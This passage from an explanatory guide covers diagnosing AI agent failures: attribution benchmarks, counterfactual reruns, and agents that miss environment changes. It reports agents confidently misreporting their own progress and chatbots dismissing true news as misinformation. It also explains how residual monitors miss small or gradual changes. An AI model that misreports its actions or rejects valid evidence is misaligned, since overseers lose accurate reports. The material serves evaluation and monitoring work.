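The shop has no simulator of its customers, but an employee could attempt the coat refund with the agent's tools and the stored responses. If the employee finds the delivery date and the refund tool would accept the payment, the task was possible. A second AI agent is a worse choice than an employee if it uses a similar model, because both agents may fail for the same reason. The archived system in the two-by-two comparison has the same weakness.

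### Failures that better tools would have prevented

Even if a task was possible, changing the agent may not be the best repair. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, studied 142 failed runs by three OpenAI models. The agents handled airline bookings, retail orders, computer files, customer records and medical records. The researchers found the first part of each task that went wrong and sorted the failures into six types:

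| Failure | Example | Change to the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The agent reads some of a patient's records and doesn't know there are more | Report how many records remain |
| Losing its place | The agent works in the wrong folder | Confirm the current folder after every move |
| Mishandling tool output | The agent has all the handling times but gets the average wrong | Return the result already calculated |
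| Breaking a domain rule | The agent changes a booking that the airline's rules protect | Check the rule inside the tool |
| Ignoring the user's instructions | The agent fills a file with its own text instead of the user's | None |
| Running out of turns or tokens | The agent fetches the same kind of data again and again | Combine steps that usually follow each other |

The medical agents failed mostly because the records tool returned only part of a patient's history by default, and the agents often didn't realize this. With GPT-4.1, 10 of 30 tasks failed this way. None did once the tool gave the total number of records, although four now ran out of tokens because the agents read much more.

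Changing only the tools raised success rates by an average of 6.7% to 12.5% across the five kinds of work. The average gain was 11.8% on the tasks the researchers had studied when designing the changes and 7.0% on new ones.

The researchers confirmed that the agents could have completed every task within the turn and token limits. A planner might therefore have solved the tasks, and the failures would then have been attributed to the agents, even where a clearer tool response would have prevented them. When the researchers gave a model only the numbers it needed, it consistently got right the calculations it had got wrong amid the other text in a run, so the models were not simply incapable.

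The refund agent can make two errors, paying a refund that the policy forbids or refusing one that it allows, and they need different fixes. The payment tool can check the policy and block a forbidden refund. That check wouldn't help the customer with the coat, because an agent that refuses a refund never calls the payment tool. Song and colleagues solve such cases by putting the answer in an earlier tool response. The order lookup could return the last day the customer can claim a refund, so the agent wouldn't have to work it out.

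### Asking a language model to find the decisive step

An employee can review a handful of runs this way, but not thousands. In automated failure attribution, a language model reads the trace and identifies the decisive step, usually defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The model may read the trace all at once or step by step.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on the benchmark in October for *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Claude Opus 5 found the marked step in 50.8% of the shorter runs, which average nine steps, and 35.7% of the longer ones, which average 29. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.8% and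 25.0%. The difference on the longer runs is probably just three runs, since all the scores there are multiples of 1/28. Opus 5 named the responsible agent, which is an easier task, in 82.1% of the longer runs.

A model's internal activations may also contain information about a failure that its answers leave out. Qwen 7B, a small open model, named the right step in at most 14.3% of the shorter runs, however the researchers prompted it. A simple classifier that they trained on the model's activations found the step in 47.6%. Operators who rent a model can't use this method because they have no access to the activations.

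The marked steps are open to doubt. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so a low score on this benchmark doesn't necessarily mean the model misread the trace.

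*Who&When Pro*, a much larger benchmark from 2026, avoids most of this uncertainty. It was built by replaying successful runs up to a chosen step, inserting an error and, according to *ReCast* (2026), keeping only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated", and tests only on 1,750 multi-agent text runs. Attribution on single-agent runs like the refund agent's may therefore be much more accurate than the Who&When scores suggest, at least when the run contains one inserted error.

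A more structured reading of the trace can help. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, which first turns a trace into a graph that records each step's purpose, action and result. It then checks separately for each of ten failure types, such as an action that doesn't fit the reasoning just before it, and picks the failure that best explains the outcome. On 303 failed runs, AgentScope with GPT-4o found the decisive step 30.0% of the time. A plain LLM judge using the same model found it 2.8% of the time when it read the whole trace at once and 8.9% when it went step by step.

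These runs come from AgentErrata, a dataset that the researchers built by inserting the same ten types of failure that AgentScope checks for. On Who&When, AgentScope's advantage disappeared with the newer GPT-5.1. AgentScope and the step-by-step judge both scored 25.4% on the shorter runs, and AgentScope scored slightly lower on the longer ones, 22.4% against 24.1%.

The completeness of the trace matters at least as much as the method used to find the fault. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs that records what each component received as well as what it produced. The best method that only read the traces named the right component in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. In a similar test that left out the inputs and the description of the system, accuracy was about 54% for the component and 17% for the step.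 Letting the method rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

The benchmarks also differ in which step they mark as the failure. Suppose the refund agent misreads the delivery date at step 3, a checking component misses the mistake at step 5, and the agent refuses the refund at step 6. Who&When generally marks the first mistake, which here is step 3. TraceElephant would mark step 5, because the system could still have recovered until then. AgentScope looks for the failure with the greatest effect on the outcome, which might be step 6. The shop should decide which of these steps it wants to find before it adopts such a tool.

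### Benchmarks in which an agent is always to blame

None of these benchmarks tests the question in this section's title very well, because nearly every label blames some part of the agent system:

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Source of the failures | Can the label blame the environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Actual failures, marked by people | No, it names an agent and a step |
| *Who&When Pro* | 12,326 | Errors inserted into successful runs | No, its error types are all mistakes by agents |
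| TraceElephant | 220 | Actual failures, marked by experts | No, it names a component and a step |
| AgentErrata | 303 | Errors inserted into successful runs | Only partly, through a category for errors while running a tool |

Requiring a diagnostic tool to blame every failure on one of the agent's mistakes can seriously distort the diagnosis. Suppose 100 refund runs fail, 30 of them because the policy lookup returned outdated text. The tool will get those 30 wrong, however well it analyzes the runs. If it finds the right step in 30% of the other 70, it is right in only 21 of the 100 runs.

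Some diagnostic tools do allow for the environment. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes unavailable services and network fluctuations among its root causes. For both, it suggests making the workflow more robust, for example by retrying, which is very different from rewriting a prompt. But these categories wouldn't cover a policy lookup that responds promptly with the wrong text.

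The shop can build its own test in the same way as *Who&When Pro*. The shop takes successful runs, makes a tool time out or return an old policy, and keeps the runs that now fail. It then checks whether its judge blames the environment when the instructions allow that answer. The test also needs some ordinary agent errors for balance.

### Changing one thing and running it again

A person or model reading a trace can only suggest why the run failed. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a completed trace isn't enough to distinguish what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it. They cite a study of 150 traces in which agents also frequently failed to verify results in successful runs. If the refund agent skipped a check before refusing the refund, it may skip the same check in many runs that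 end well.

Their November paper calls for executed counterfactuals. The investigator restores the run to a point before the failure, changes only the suspected cause and lets the same agent continue. If the tracking service sent the delivery date in the wrong format, the shop could try three versions of the run:

- Leave everything as it was and let the agent decide again. If it now usually pays the refund, the original refusal was partly bad luck.
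- Replace the tracking response with one in the documented format. If the agent pays much more often than in the unchanged reruns, the faulty response contributed to the refusal.
- Keep the faulty response but correct the agent's reading of the date. If this helps just as much, the refusal depended on the misreading, and an agent that handled unusual dates better would have avoided it.

The last two changes may both work. The tracking service then caused the problem, and the agent could have prevented it.

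*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software for experiments of this kind. The software can change an action or an observation, rerun the agent from that point many times and measure how the distribution of outcomes shifts. One rerun with the change and one without would prove very little, but if the agent pays the refund in 2 of 20 unchanged reruns and 14 of 20 with the corrected date, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.0002. The software's creator has so far validated it only on two artificial models of cause and effect, so its accuracy on real failures is unknown.

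DoVer has had more realistic tests. It divides a failed run into separate attempts, proposes a cause for each, edits the plan or a message at that point and reruns the system from there. The edits turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of web research tasks, 28% on a set of general assistant tasks and 49% on a set of math problems. The reruns confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the proposed causes and left the others undecided. Ma and colleagues also found that any one of several edits could rescue the same run, which means that such a run has no single decisive step.

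A rerun can also succeed by chance. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a dataset on which rerunning the agent without any guidance repaired 6.9% of failures. The chance of a lucky success grows when a method tries several corrections. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if any of its proposed corrections leads to success. If a method tries five useless corrections and each rerun has a 6.9% chance of succeeding anyway, at least one will succeed 30% of the time (1 − 0.931⁵). Rerunning the agent without guidance shows how much of an apparent repair is luck.

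Even a reliable repair doesn't prove where the fault was. If the policy lookup returns outdated text, the shop can make the agent decide correctly by adding the new return period to its system prompt. But the lookup was at fault, and it will cause the same mistake in any other agent that uses it. To test whether the lookup caused the failure, the shop has to change only the lookup's response.

The restored run must also match the original closely. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points and restored it, using a fixed program in place of a model. The environment's tools failed at random, 5% of the time in one experiment and 20% in another. Copies restored from the same point always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points in the first experiment and 20 in the second. The saved state left out the position in the sequence of random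 numbers that determined when tools failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

An investigator should compare an unchanged rerun with the original, because comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed the problem. None of the differences affected the final result, because the program kept retrying until it succeeded. Nobody has measured how much such differences would affect a language-model agent. With a rented model, an exact match may be impossible, in which case the shop would have to compare the outcomes of many reruns.

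The investigator also has to choose a starting point where the change still makes sense. If the agent has already paid a refund by mistake, deleting the mistake from its history doesn't bring the money back, so the agent would continue with a history that contradicts the order database. The shop should restart the run from a point before the payment, with a copy of the database from that moment.

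## Whether agents notice that their environment has changed

Two incidents suggest that the shop shouldn't count on its refund agent to be the first to report a change, even though the agent reads every order, message and policy text before anyone at the shop does. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, and the model denied that it was 2025. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’*, Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches, and it replied that he was trying to trick it. VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause* explains that the model's search tool was off. Once Karpathy turned it on, the model accepted the date and, as Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports, apologized.

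On January 3, 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, WIRED asked several chatbots about the raid. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes ChatGPT's answer, "That didn't happen." Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, adds that ChatGPT attributed the "confusion" to factors such as sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, a search service, also got it wrong. Google's chatbot got it right, and Claude searched the web and corrected itself.

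### Old knowledge against new evidence

Both events happened after the models' training data ended. Gemini 3's data ran through 2024, and those of the ChatGPT version that WIRED used ended in September 2024. A model in this position has to set what it learned in training against what it is now told. Bayes' rule describes how the two should combine:

odds of a change after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | change) / P(evidence | no change)

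Suppose a model starts out 1% confident that the year is 2025. A user could easily fake a screenshot showing that date, so the screenshot might be only three times as likely if the year really is 2025 as if it isn't. Seeing it would raise the model's confidence to about 3%. A search result that the model fetches itself is much harder to fake. If that result is 1,000 times as likely when the year is 2025, it would raise the model's confidence from 1% to 91%. But if the model had started at one in a million, the same result would raise its confidence to only 0.1%.

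Language models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but it may explain why a live search persuaded Gemini when screenshots of searches had not. Some of this suspicion is useful. If a customer writes that the return period is now 90 days, the refund agent should look up the policy rather than believe the claim.

A search tool helps only if the model uses it. WIRED described chatbots' wrong answers about Maduro as expected behavior for models whose training data end at a fixed date. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they* argues that if the end date were the real limit, ChatGPT would have given outdated answers every time, and researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found that it didn't.

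### A record that changes after the agent has read it

An agent's knowledge can also go out of date within a single task. The refund agent might read the policy, spend several minutes on the order history, and then pay a refund under a rule the shop has since changed. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated workplace to test this.

In one task, the agent has to book a clinic appointment that fits the information in its mail, its calendar and a booking portal. A page on the portal shows where a session will take place. After the agent has loaded that page, its next request to the booking form changes the session's location in the database. The agent isn't told about the change, but it can reopen the page at any time. The experiment used 16 versions of the task, each with a limit of 48 actions, and varied what the agent saw just before it confirmed the booking: nothing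 extra, a reminder to check the session and a link to the page, or the same reminder and link with the current location.

In the other task, the agent approves insurance claims. The correct amount is

approved amount = min(claim − deductible, current limit)

For example, a $900 claim with a $100 deductible should pay $800 if the policy limit is $1,000. If the limit falls to $500 after the agent has read the policy, the correct payment is $500. Before approving the claim, the agent saw either the current policy or no new information.

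| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

In the clinic, 13 versions succeeded when the agent was shown the current location but not when it was given the reminder, and none did the reverse (p ≈ 0.0002, or 0.003 after correcting for all 12 of the paper's main tests). The reminder alone added two successes out of 16, which could easily be chance. Opus 5 followed the link in only one of the 16 runs. It passed all three control runs in which an unrelated session moved, so it could do the task when the relevant location stayed the same. Showing the location also saves the agent a few of its 48 actions,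 which may explain some of the benefit.

In the insurance task, by contrast, Opus 5 requested the policy again after the change in all ten runs with nothing extra. Sonnet 5 did so in one run and applied the old limit in the other nine. Opus 5 may have checked here and not in the clinic because the insurance instructions mention the policy in force at approval, while the clinic instructions contain no such hint. The insurance results are also less certain. Sonnet 5's improvement has a p-value of 0.008 before correction and 0.08 after it, and Gemini's has a p-value of 0.06 even before correction.

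For the refund shop, the safest design is probably to have the payment tool show the current policy text just before the agent pays. A general reminder in the system prompt would be easier to add, but the clinic results suggest it might do little.

### Checking that the agent really missed the change

A test of this kind can also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. The change might happen before the agent has read the old value, or the promised notice might never reach the model. Before running any model, Kadu and colleagues therefore use scripts to check that the change happens once and at the right moment, that the task remains solvable, and that the grader can distinguish correct from incorrect behavior. They found 11 defects in their own system while developing it, seven of which affected runs that the faulty code had already graded.

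The researchers also tested the grading by tampering with the records of finished runs, for instance by altering the recorded time of the change. For one set of cases, GPT-6 was given only the rules and the record format, and it specified how to corrupt the records. The grading system caught 24 of 26 corrupted records, gave no verdict on the other two, and accepted all ten valid ones.

A Gemini agent designed a second, harder set of cases and wrote the code that produced them. The system caught 25 of 39 corrupted records, while simple checks of the logs caught only 4. The system counted 12 corrupted records as clean and rejected 3 of 16 valid ones. The researchers dispute 19 of the Gemini agent's expected verdicts, so the true error rate is unclear. A team that runs its own tests should read some of the failures before it concludes that its agent missed a change.

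### Changes that break something

Unlike an outdated clinic location, many software changes produce an error message, for instance when an agent tries to save a file in a folder that has become read-only. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies such changes in agents that work through a command line. Its system, AGNI, takes a task that an agent has already solved, finds an unstated assumption behind the solution, and changes the environment to make that assumption false. It keeps the new version only if the old solution now fails and another one works.

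Seven models attempted each original and changed task five times. Their average success rate fell from 84.1% on the original tasks to 53.4% on the changed ones in the first set, from 63.6% to 37.6% in the second and from 56.2% to 39.8% in the third. A model's success on the original tasks did not reliably predict its success on the changed ones. In the first set, GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of the original tasks and Kimi-2.6 solved 92.7%, but GPT-5.4-mini solved 61.9% of the changed tasks and Kimi-2.6 solved 74.7%.

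To find out where the agents went wrong, the researchers had a language model label each step of the runs on the first set. Two of the models compare as follows:

| Share of runs with a changed environment | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized that something was different | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the change | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the approach | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

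Grok-4.20 recognized changes as often as GPT-5.5 but was much less likely to work out what had changed. Weaker models more often retried an approach that had already failed. GPT-5.5 also did better on the original tasks (97.0% against 71.9%), so part of the gap in the last row reflects general ability. The comparison probably also favors GPT-5.5 because AGNI used it to build the tasks and discarded any changed task that GPT-5.5 never solved.

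When the instructions described the change in advance, the models regained 71.7% of the lost performance on average. So most of the loss came from having to discover and diagnose the change during the run, and the rest from the difficulty of working around it. Operators who already know about a change can therefore avoid much of the loss by telling the agent.

Training can also help. When Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on ordinary command-line tasks, its success rate on changed tasks rose only from 7.1% to 11.1%. When changed tasks made up half the training set, the rate reached 27.6%, with almost no loss on ordinary tasks.

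### Rules that change without an error message

A change may also show up only as worse results. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a series of decisions governed by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the agent supervises a factory schedule and chooses one of four interventions, from leaving the order of work alone to moving work to other machines. Three of the available measurements determine which choice is best. The agent can test invented cases to learn the rule, and it receives a score after each batch of real decisions. At some point, the rule changes without the agent being told. A different measurement replaces one of the three, and another of the original three begins to count in the opposite direction.

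The researchers asked each agent which measurements mattered, and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end. In 36.3% of 2,037 episodes, the agent gave identical answers both times. The share ranged from 12.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna.

The share of episodes with identical answers is only a rough measure of how often agents miss a change. Some agents had never worked out the first rule, so they had no correct belief to revise. Different answers also don't prove that an agent noticed the change. Llama-3.1-8B gave identical answers in only 33.3% of episodes, but in 91.4% it identified neither the full replacement nor the reversal.

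The scores after each batch are more direct evidence of harm. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100, the six models that had learned something useful lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

Agents had particular trouble noticing when the meaning of a measurement reversed. They identified 10.8% of the reversals but 33.5% of the individual changes involved in replacing a measurement. In one factory episode, stronger intervention was initially needed when the production rate fell, but after the change it was needed when the rate rose. GPT-6 Sol tested two cases that differed only in this rate, which gave it the evidence it needed to identify the reversal, but it still reported the old direction at the end. On one real decision, it chose the strongest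 intervention and scored −0.33, when the best choice would have scored 0.5.

Requiring a minimum number of tests raised the average from 33.9 to 53.8 per episode but did not improve the agents' decisions. Repeating old tests may be more useful than inventing new ones. In episodes where a model repeated more of its earlier tests after the change, it tended to identify the change better (a rank correlation of 0.37). The agents may have repeated tests because they already suspected a change, so this doesn't prove that repetition helped.

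Repeating old tests is still useful because it lets an agent check its environment, much as the shop uses fixed test inputs to check the agent. If the same query returns a different response, the environment or the data path has probably changed. The refund agent could look up the same policy page at the start of each day and compare the text with the previous day's.

People seem to use this method more than models do. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested people and models on 43 small grid worlds written in Autumn, a programming language for simple simulated environments. In the change-detection task, the participant first explores a world freely, then enters a version in which one rule changes partway through, and has to name the first moment the world behaves differently. Naming the correct moment earns full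 marks, a later one earns partial marks, and an earlier one earns none.

People did better than all five models on this task and on the two others in the benchmark. The comparison favors people somewhat, because the researchers took the 80th percentile of about 20 human scores for each problem but gave each model only one attempt. The models date from 2025, including o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and newer ones may do better.

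During exploration, people devoted about an eighth of their distinct actions to resetting the world and another eighth to waiting to see what would happen. No model devoted more than 7% to the two combined. After a reset, people also tended to repeat their earlier actions, which can show whether the same steps still have the same effect. The models often kept using the old rules even after recognizing evidence against them, especially in a task that involved predicting hidden parts of the grid.

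### Judging whether an action worked

An agent that reports on its environment also has to know what its own actions achieved. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models control a simulated character in household scenes. After each action, the model reported whether the task had moved forward, stayed the same or moved backward, and how confident it was. In about half of the 800 runs, which covered 100 tasks, the simulator interfered without an error message, for example by making the character drop an object.

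The models recognized real progress fairly well but often reported progress when nothing relevant had changed. In one run, the character ate an eggplant and the model recorded that the character had eaten the bread. The models also missed setbacks. In another run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash correctly reported progress after the character picked up a mop. The simulator then made the character drop the mop, and the model reported no change. It reported 99% confidence both times.

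These errors also affected the models' forecasts. When a false report of progress coincided with a new forecast of the final result, the predicted share of the task completed rose by an average of 30.6 points, while forecast accuracy fell by 27.3 points. If the refund agent wrongly believes a payment has gone through, it might likewise close the case and tell the customer the money is on its way.

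The models' confidence still contained some information. For judgments about the latest action, correct reports received higher confidence than wrong ones between 53% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 83% (GPT-6.1 Terra) of the time, where chance would be 50%. A shop could have staff review its agent's least confident reports first, after checking on its own cases that low confidence goes with errors. It would still need to sample the confident reports, or it would miss cases like the mop.

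### Changes that shouldn't matter

Changes that are irrelevant to an agent's task can also make it less reliable. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) changed the wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone of a desktop computer on which agents performed everyday tasks. They ran each task three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded all three times on 61.2% of tasks when the desktop was unchanged, and on 55.7% when two of the three attempts took place on altered desktops. GPT-5's rate fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi 2.5's barely changed.

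The researchers describe all five changes as cosmetic, although a time zone could matter in a task that involves dates. If the right answers stayed the same, this is a covariate shift, and the two-by-two comparison would correctly attribute the extra errors to the new cases. The agent needs to become less sensitive to the appearance of the screen, but its instructions don't need correcting.

An agent that reports every difference it sees would therefore send its operator too many alarms about trivial changes, such as new icons. The shop can test for both missed changes and false alarms by changing the return period in some stored runs and only the page layout in others. A useful agent would report the new return period and keep working normally when only the layout changes.

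### A separate model that forecasts what should happen next

An operator can use a separate predictor to check for changes instead of asking the agent. In robotics, the predictor is often a world model, which learns from experience how the environment responds to each action. A monitor compares the model's forecasts with what then happens and raises an alarm when the difference, called the residual, is unusually large.

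Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, built such a monitor from DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world model and trains the robot's behavior largely inside it. At each moment, the world model forecasts the next 15 steps. For a single measurement x, such as speed, the residual is

e = (1/15) Σᵢ |forecast of x at step i − actual x at step i|

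The monitor averages this over all measurements. It calculates a second residual for the reward, the score that measures how well the robot is doing. If either residual moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average, the robot begins to retrain itself.

In a simulation of a two-legged walker, the researchers halved the gear ratio of a random joint. The walker began to fall, and the reward residual rose. Retraining restored most of the walker's performance in under 10,000 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time. The method also detected weakened motors in one leg of a simulated four-legged robot, although at least one attempt at retraining never stabilized.

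The researchers then moved a model trained in simulation to a real one-tenth-scale car. The residual for the measurements surged at once and the car began to crash. After about eight minutes of retraining, it drove steadily again. Later, they put socks on the rear wheels to make them slip. The reward fell by about 20%, but the average residual for the measurements hardly changed, because only the forecasts of how fast the car was turning had become clearly worse.

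For example, suppose the monitor averages 20 measurements, each with a typical error of 1, and the socks raise one of those errors to 5. The average rises only from 1 to 1.2. If it normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, that is a rise of two standard deviations, too small to trigger an alarm. Monitoring each measurement separately would reveal the problem but cause more false alarms, as with the many fields of an order record. The monitor can also miss a slow change, because the recent average rises along with the residual.

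A large residual also doesn't show that the world has changed. It can be split into three parts:

actual − forecast = (new behavior − old behavior) + (old behavior − forecast) + noise

Part of a residual can come from a change in the world, and part from an error that the world model would have made anyway. Suppose the model forecasts that the car will turn at 20 degrees per second and it turns at 30. The car's behavior has changed if it used to turn at 20 in that corner, but not if it always turned at 30 there and the model never learned that corner. The residual is 10 degrees per second in both cases, and a faulty sensor could produce the same residual. The error after the move from simulation to the real car was largely of the second kind, because the lab hadn't changed and the model had learned from an imperfect simulation of it.

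The cause of an alarm matters because the robot retrains after every alarm. Retraining may be right if the world has changed or the forecasts were poor, since the robot needs a better model either way. But if a sensor is broken, retraining will fit the model to faulty readings.

The shop could build a forecaster that predicts what each tool will return. If it predicted delivery times to Canada accurately for months and is now wrong every day, the errors are unlikely to come from poor forecasting, provided the forecaster hasn't changed. The shop can check that by rerunning it on stored inputs. The shop has no earlier forecasts for a product it has just started selling, so it can conclude very little from a large error until it has other evidence, such as the carrier's invoices.

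## Weighing evidence and choosing a response in ambiguous cases

An operator often has to respond before tests have identified the cause. The evidence may be one odd observation or a few cases, several things may have changed in the same week, or two sources may disagree. The operator can still estimate how likely each cause is and choose the response with the lowest expected loss.

### One report, two reports and a copy

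Suppose the shop refunds the difference if a price falls soon after a purchase. A customer bought a coat for $120, and the price feed now lists it at $90. Each day, 0.5% of the shop's prices change. The feed reports 95% of real changes, but it also reports a change for 1% of unchanged prices.

Out of 100,000 prices, 500 will have changed, and the feed will report 475 of them, along with 995 changes that never happened. So only 475 of the 1,470 reported changes, or about 32%, are real. The feed is right about 99% of all prices, but most of the changes it reports are false because real changes are so rare.

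Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds. The odds of a change start at 1 to 199, and the report multiplies them by 95% / 1% = 95. A second, independent source with the same error rates multiplies them by 95 again, which raises the probability to about 98%. But if the second source copies its prices from the feed, it would list the coat at $90 whether or not the price had fallen, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 32%.

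| Evidence | Probability that the price changed |
|---|---|
| No report | 0.5% |
| One report | 32% |
| One report and nine copies of it | 32% |
| Two independent reports | 98% |
| Two reports, with a 10% chance that the second is a copy | 81% |
| One report, while an equally good independent source shows no change | 2.4% |

The number of independent sources matters far more than the number of reports, because even a slight chance that one source copied another makes the second report much weaker evidence. An independent source would repeat the feed's false alarm only 1% of the time, but a source with a 10% chance of copying the feed would repeat it 10.9% of the time.

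When two sources conflict, the shop should check whether one of them is out of date. A price list that updates overnight can't show a change made this morning, so a mismatch between the list and the feed is weak evidence that the feed is wrong.

### Telling faulty sensors from real events

Engineers face the same problem with networks of sensors. If one thermometer in a forest suddenly reads 20 degrees higher, it may be broken or there may be a fire. A fire should soon warm the neighboring thermometers too, whereas many faults affect only one. *Online Fault-Tolerant Dynamic Event Region Detection in Sensor Networks via Trust Model* (Wang and Liu, 2016) uses neighboring readings to calculate how far to trust each sensor. If a sensor's trust value falls below a threshold, the system temporarily stops relying on its reading.

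Agreement is weaker evidence if the sensors can fail together. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) compares each sensor with the ones most similar to it and considers cases where a whole cluster of neighbors fails at once. Suppose a fire breaks out near a group of thermometers on 0.5% of days, and a fault in their shared power supply makes them all read high on 0.1% of days. The probability of a fire can't exceed 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, no matter how many of them read high. Only a sensor with its own power supply could raise it further.

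Checking a reading against its neighbors can also hide a real event, because a small fire that reaches only one thermometer looks just like a fault. *The Perils of Detecting Measurement Faults in Environmental Monitoring Networks* (2019) examines whether standard fault detectors misclassify events in this way. The shop would run the same risk if it dismissed a new rule because the rule affected only one product.

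A single fault can also make healthy sensors look broken, because the system checks each reading against a prediction from related ones. *A Probabilistic Model For Sensor Validation* (2013) uses the pattern of apparent faults to find the real one. For example, a wrong parcel weight at the shop would also make the shipping cost and product type look wrong. If exactly the fields related to weight look wrong, weight is probably the faulty field. If the pattern matches no single field, at least two fields must be faulty.

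### Language models can mistake copies for confirmation

An operator might ask a language model to weigh conflicting reports. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested how four models handle copies. They invented people, made false claims about them, and showed the models news reports of those claims:

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three, with a note that they are one source |
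|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The figures are the share of false claims that each model accepted. The two small models treated copies as confirmation and largely ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note, and even without the note, the copies did not significantly change its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always accepted a claim on the basis of a single unverified report. The models accepted true and false claims about invented people at about the same rate, because the reports were their only evidence.

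A model may also recognize the better source without relying on it. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models almost always identified which source had the better track record, but swapping the records changed their final choices by at most 4 percentage points. Instructions help only partly. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), telling models to consider credibility and repetition weakened the effect of repetition in the OLMo models but did not restore their original preferences between sources.

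Dealing with copies before the model reads anything is safer. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) groups records by source, so that repetition can't add weight whatever the model does. Metales and colleagues kept one report from each group of copies. On real news articles with inserted claims, this cut the share of lies that phi4 accepted from around 60% to 9%. When another model had reworded the copies and added invented details, phi4 still accepted 34%.

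Copies are hard to identify in news because the text may be the only clue. This is easier for the shop because it can record which database supplies each page and count each database once.

### Few cases and several possible causes

Small samples need the same caution as a single report. Suppose the shop's agent has handled five returns of a new product and made two errors. The raw error rate is 40%, but the agent's 4% error rate on other products is also relevant. If the shop counts that record as 50 cases with two errors, its estimate for the new product is (2 + 2) / (50 + 5), or about 7%. If it later finds 20 errors in 50 returns of the new product, the estimate rises to 22%. The weight of 50 is a judgment, and it should be lower if the new product is very different from the others.

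When several things may have changed, evidence for one cause can make another less likely. Suppose that in any month there is a 10% chance of a harmful harness update and, independently, a 10% chance of a harmful change in customer requests. Either would fully explain a rise in errors. Once errors rise, the probability of a harmful harness update goes from 10% to 53% (0.10 / 0.19). If the shop then confirms the harmful change in requests, that probability drops back to 10%, because the change already explains the rise.

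The harness could still be at fault, and the argument fails if the confirmed change is too small to explain the whole rise. If the new requests account for three of the five points, the shop still has to explain the other two. It can reverse one change at a time or run the two-by-two comparison.

### Estimating when a change happened

A single bad day is also weak evidence, but several in a row can be convincing. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, apply Bayes' rule to a stream of data. Their method tracks the run length, which is the time since the last change. It doesn't settle on one run length but keeps a probability for each, and updates them all whenever a new observation arrives:

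P(run grows to r + 1) ∝ P(run was r) × fit(r) × (1 − H)

P(run restarts at 0) ∝ Σᵣ P(run was r) × fit(r) × H

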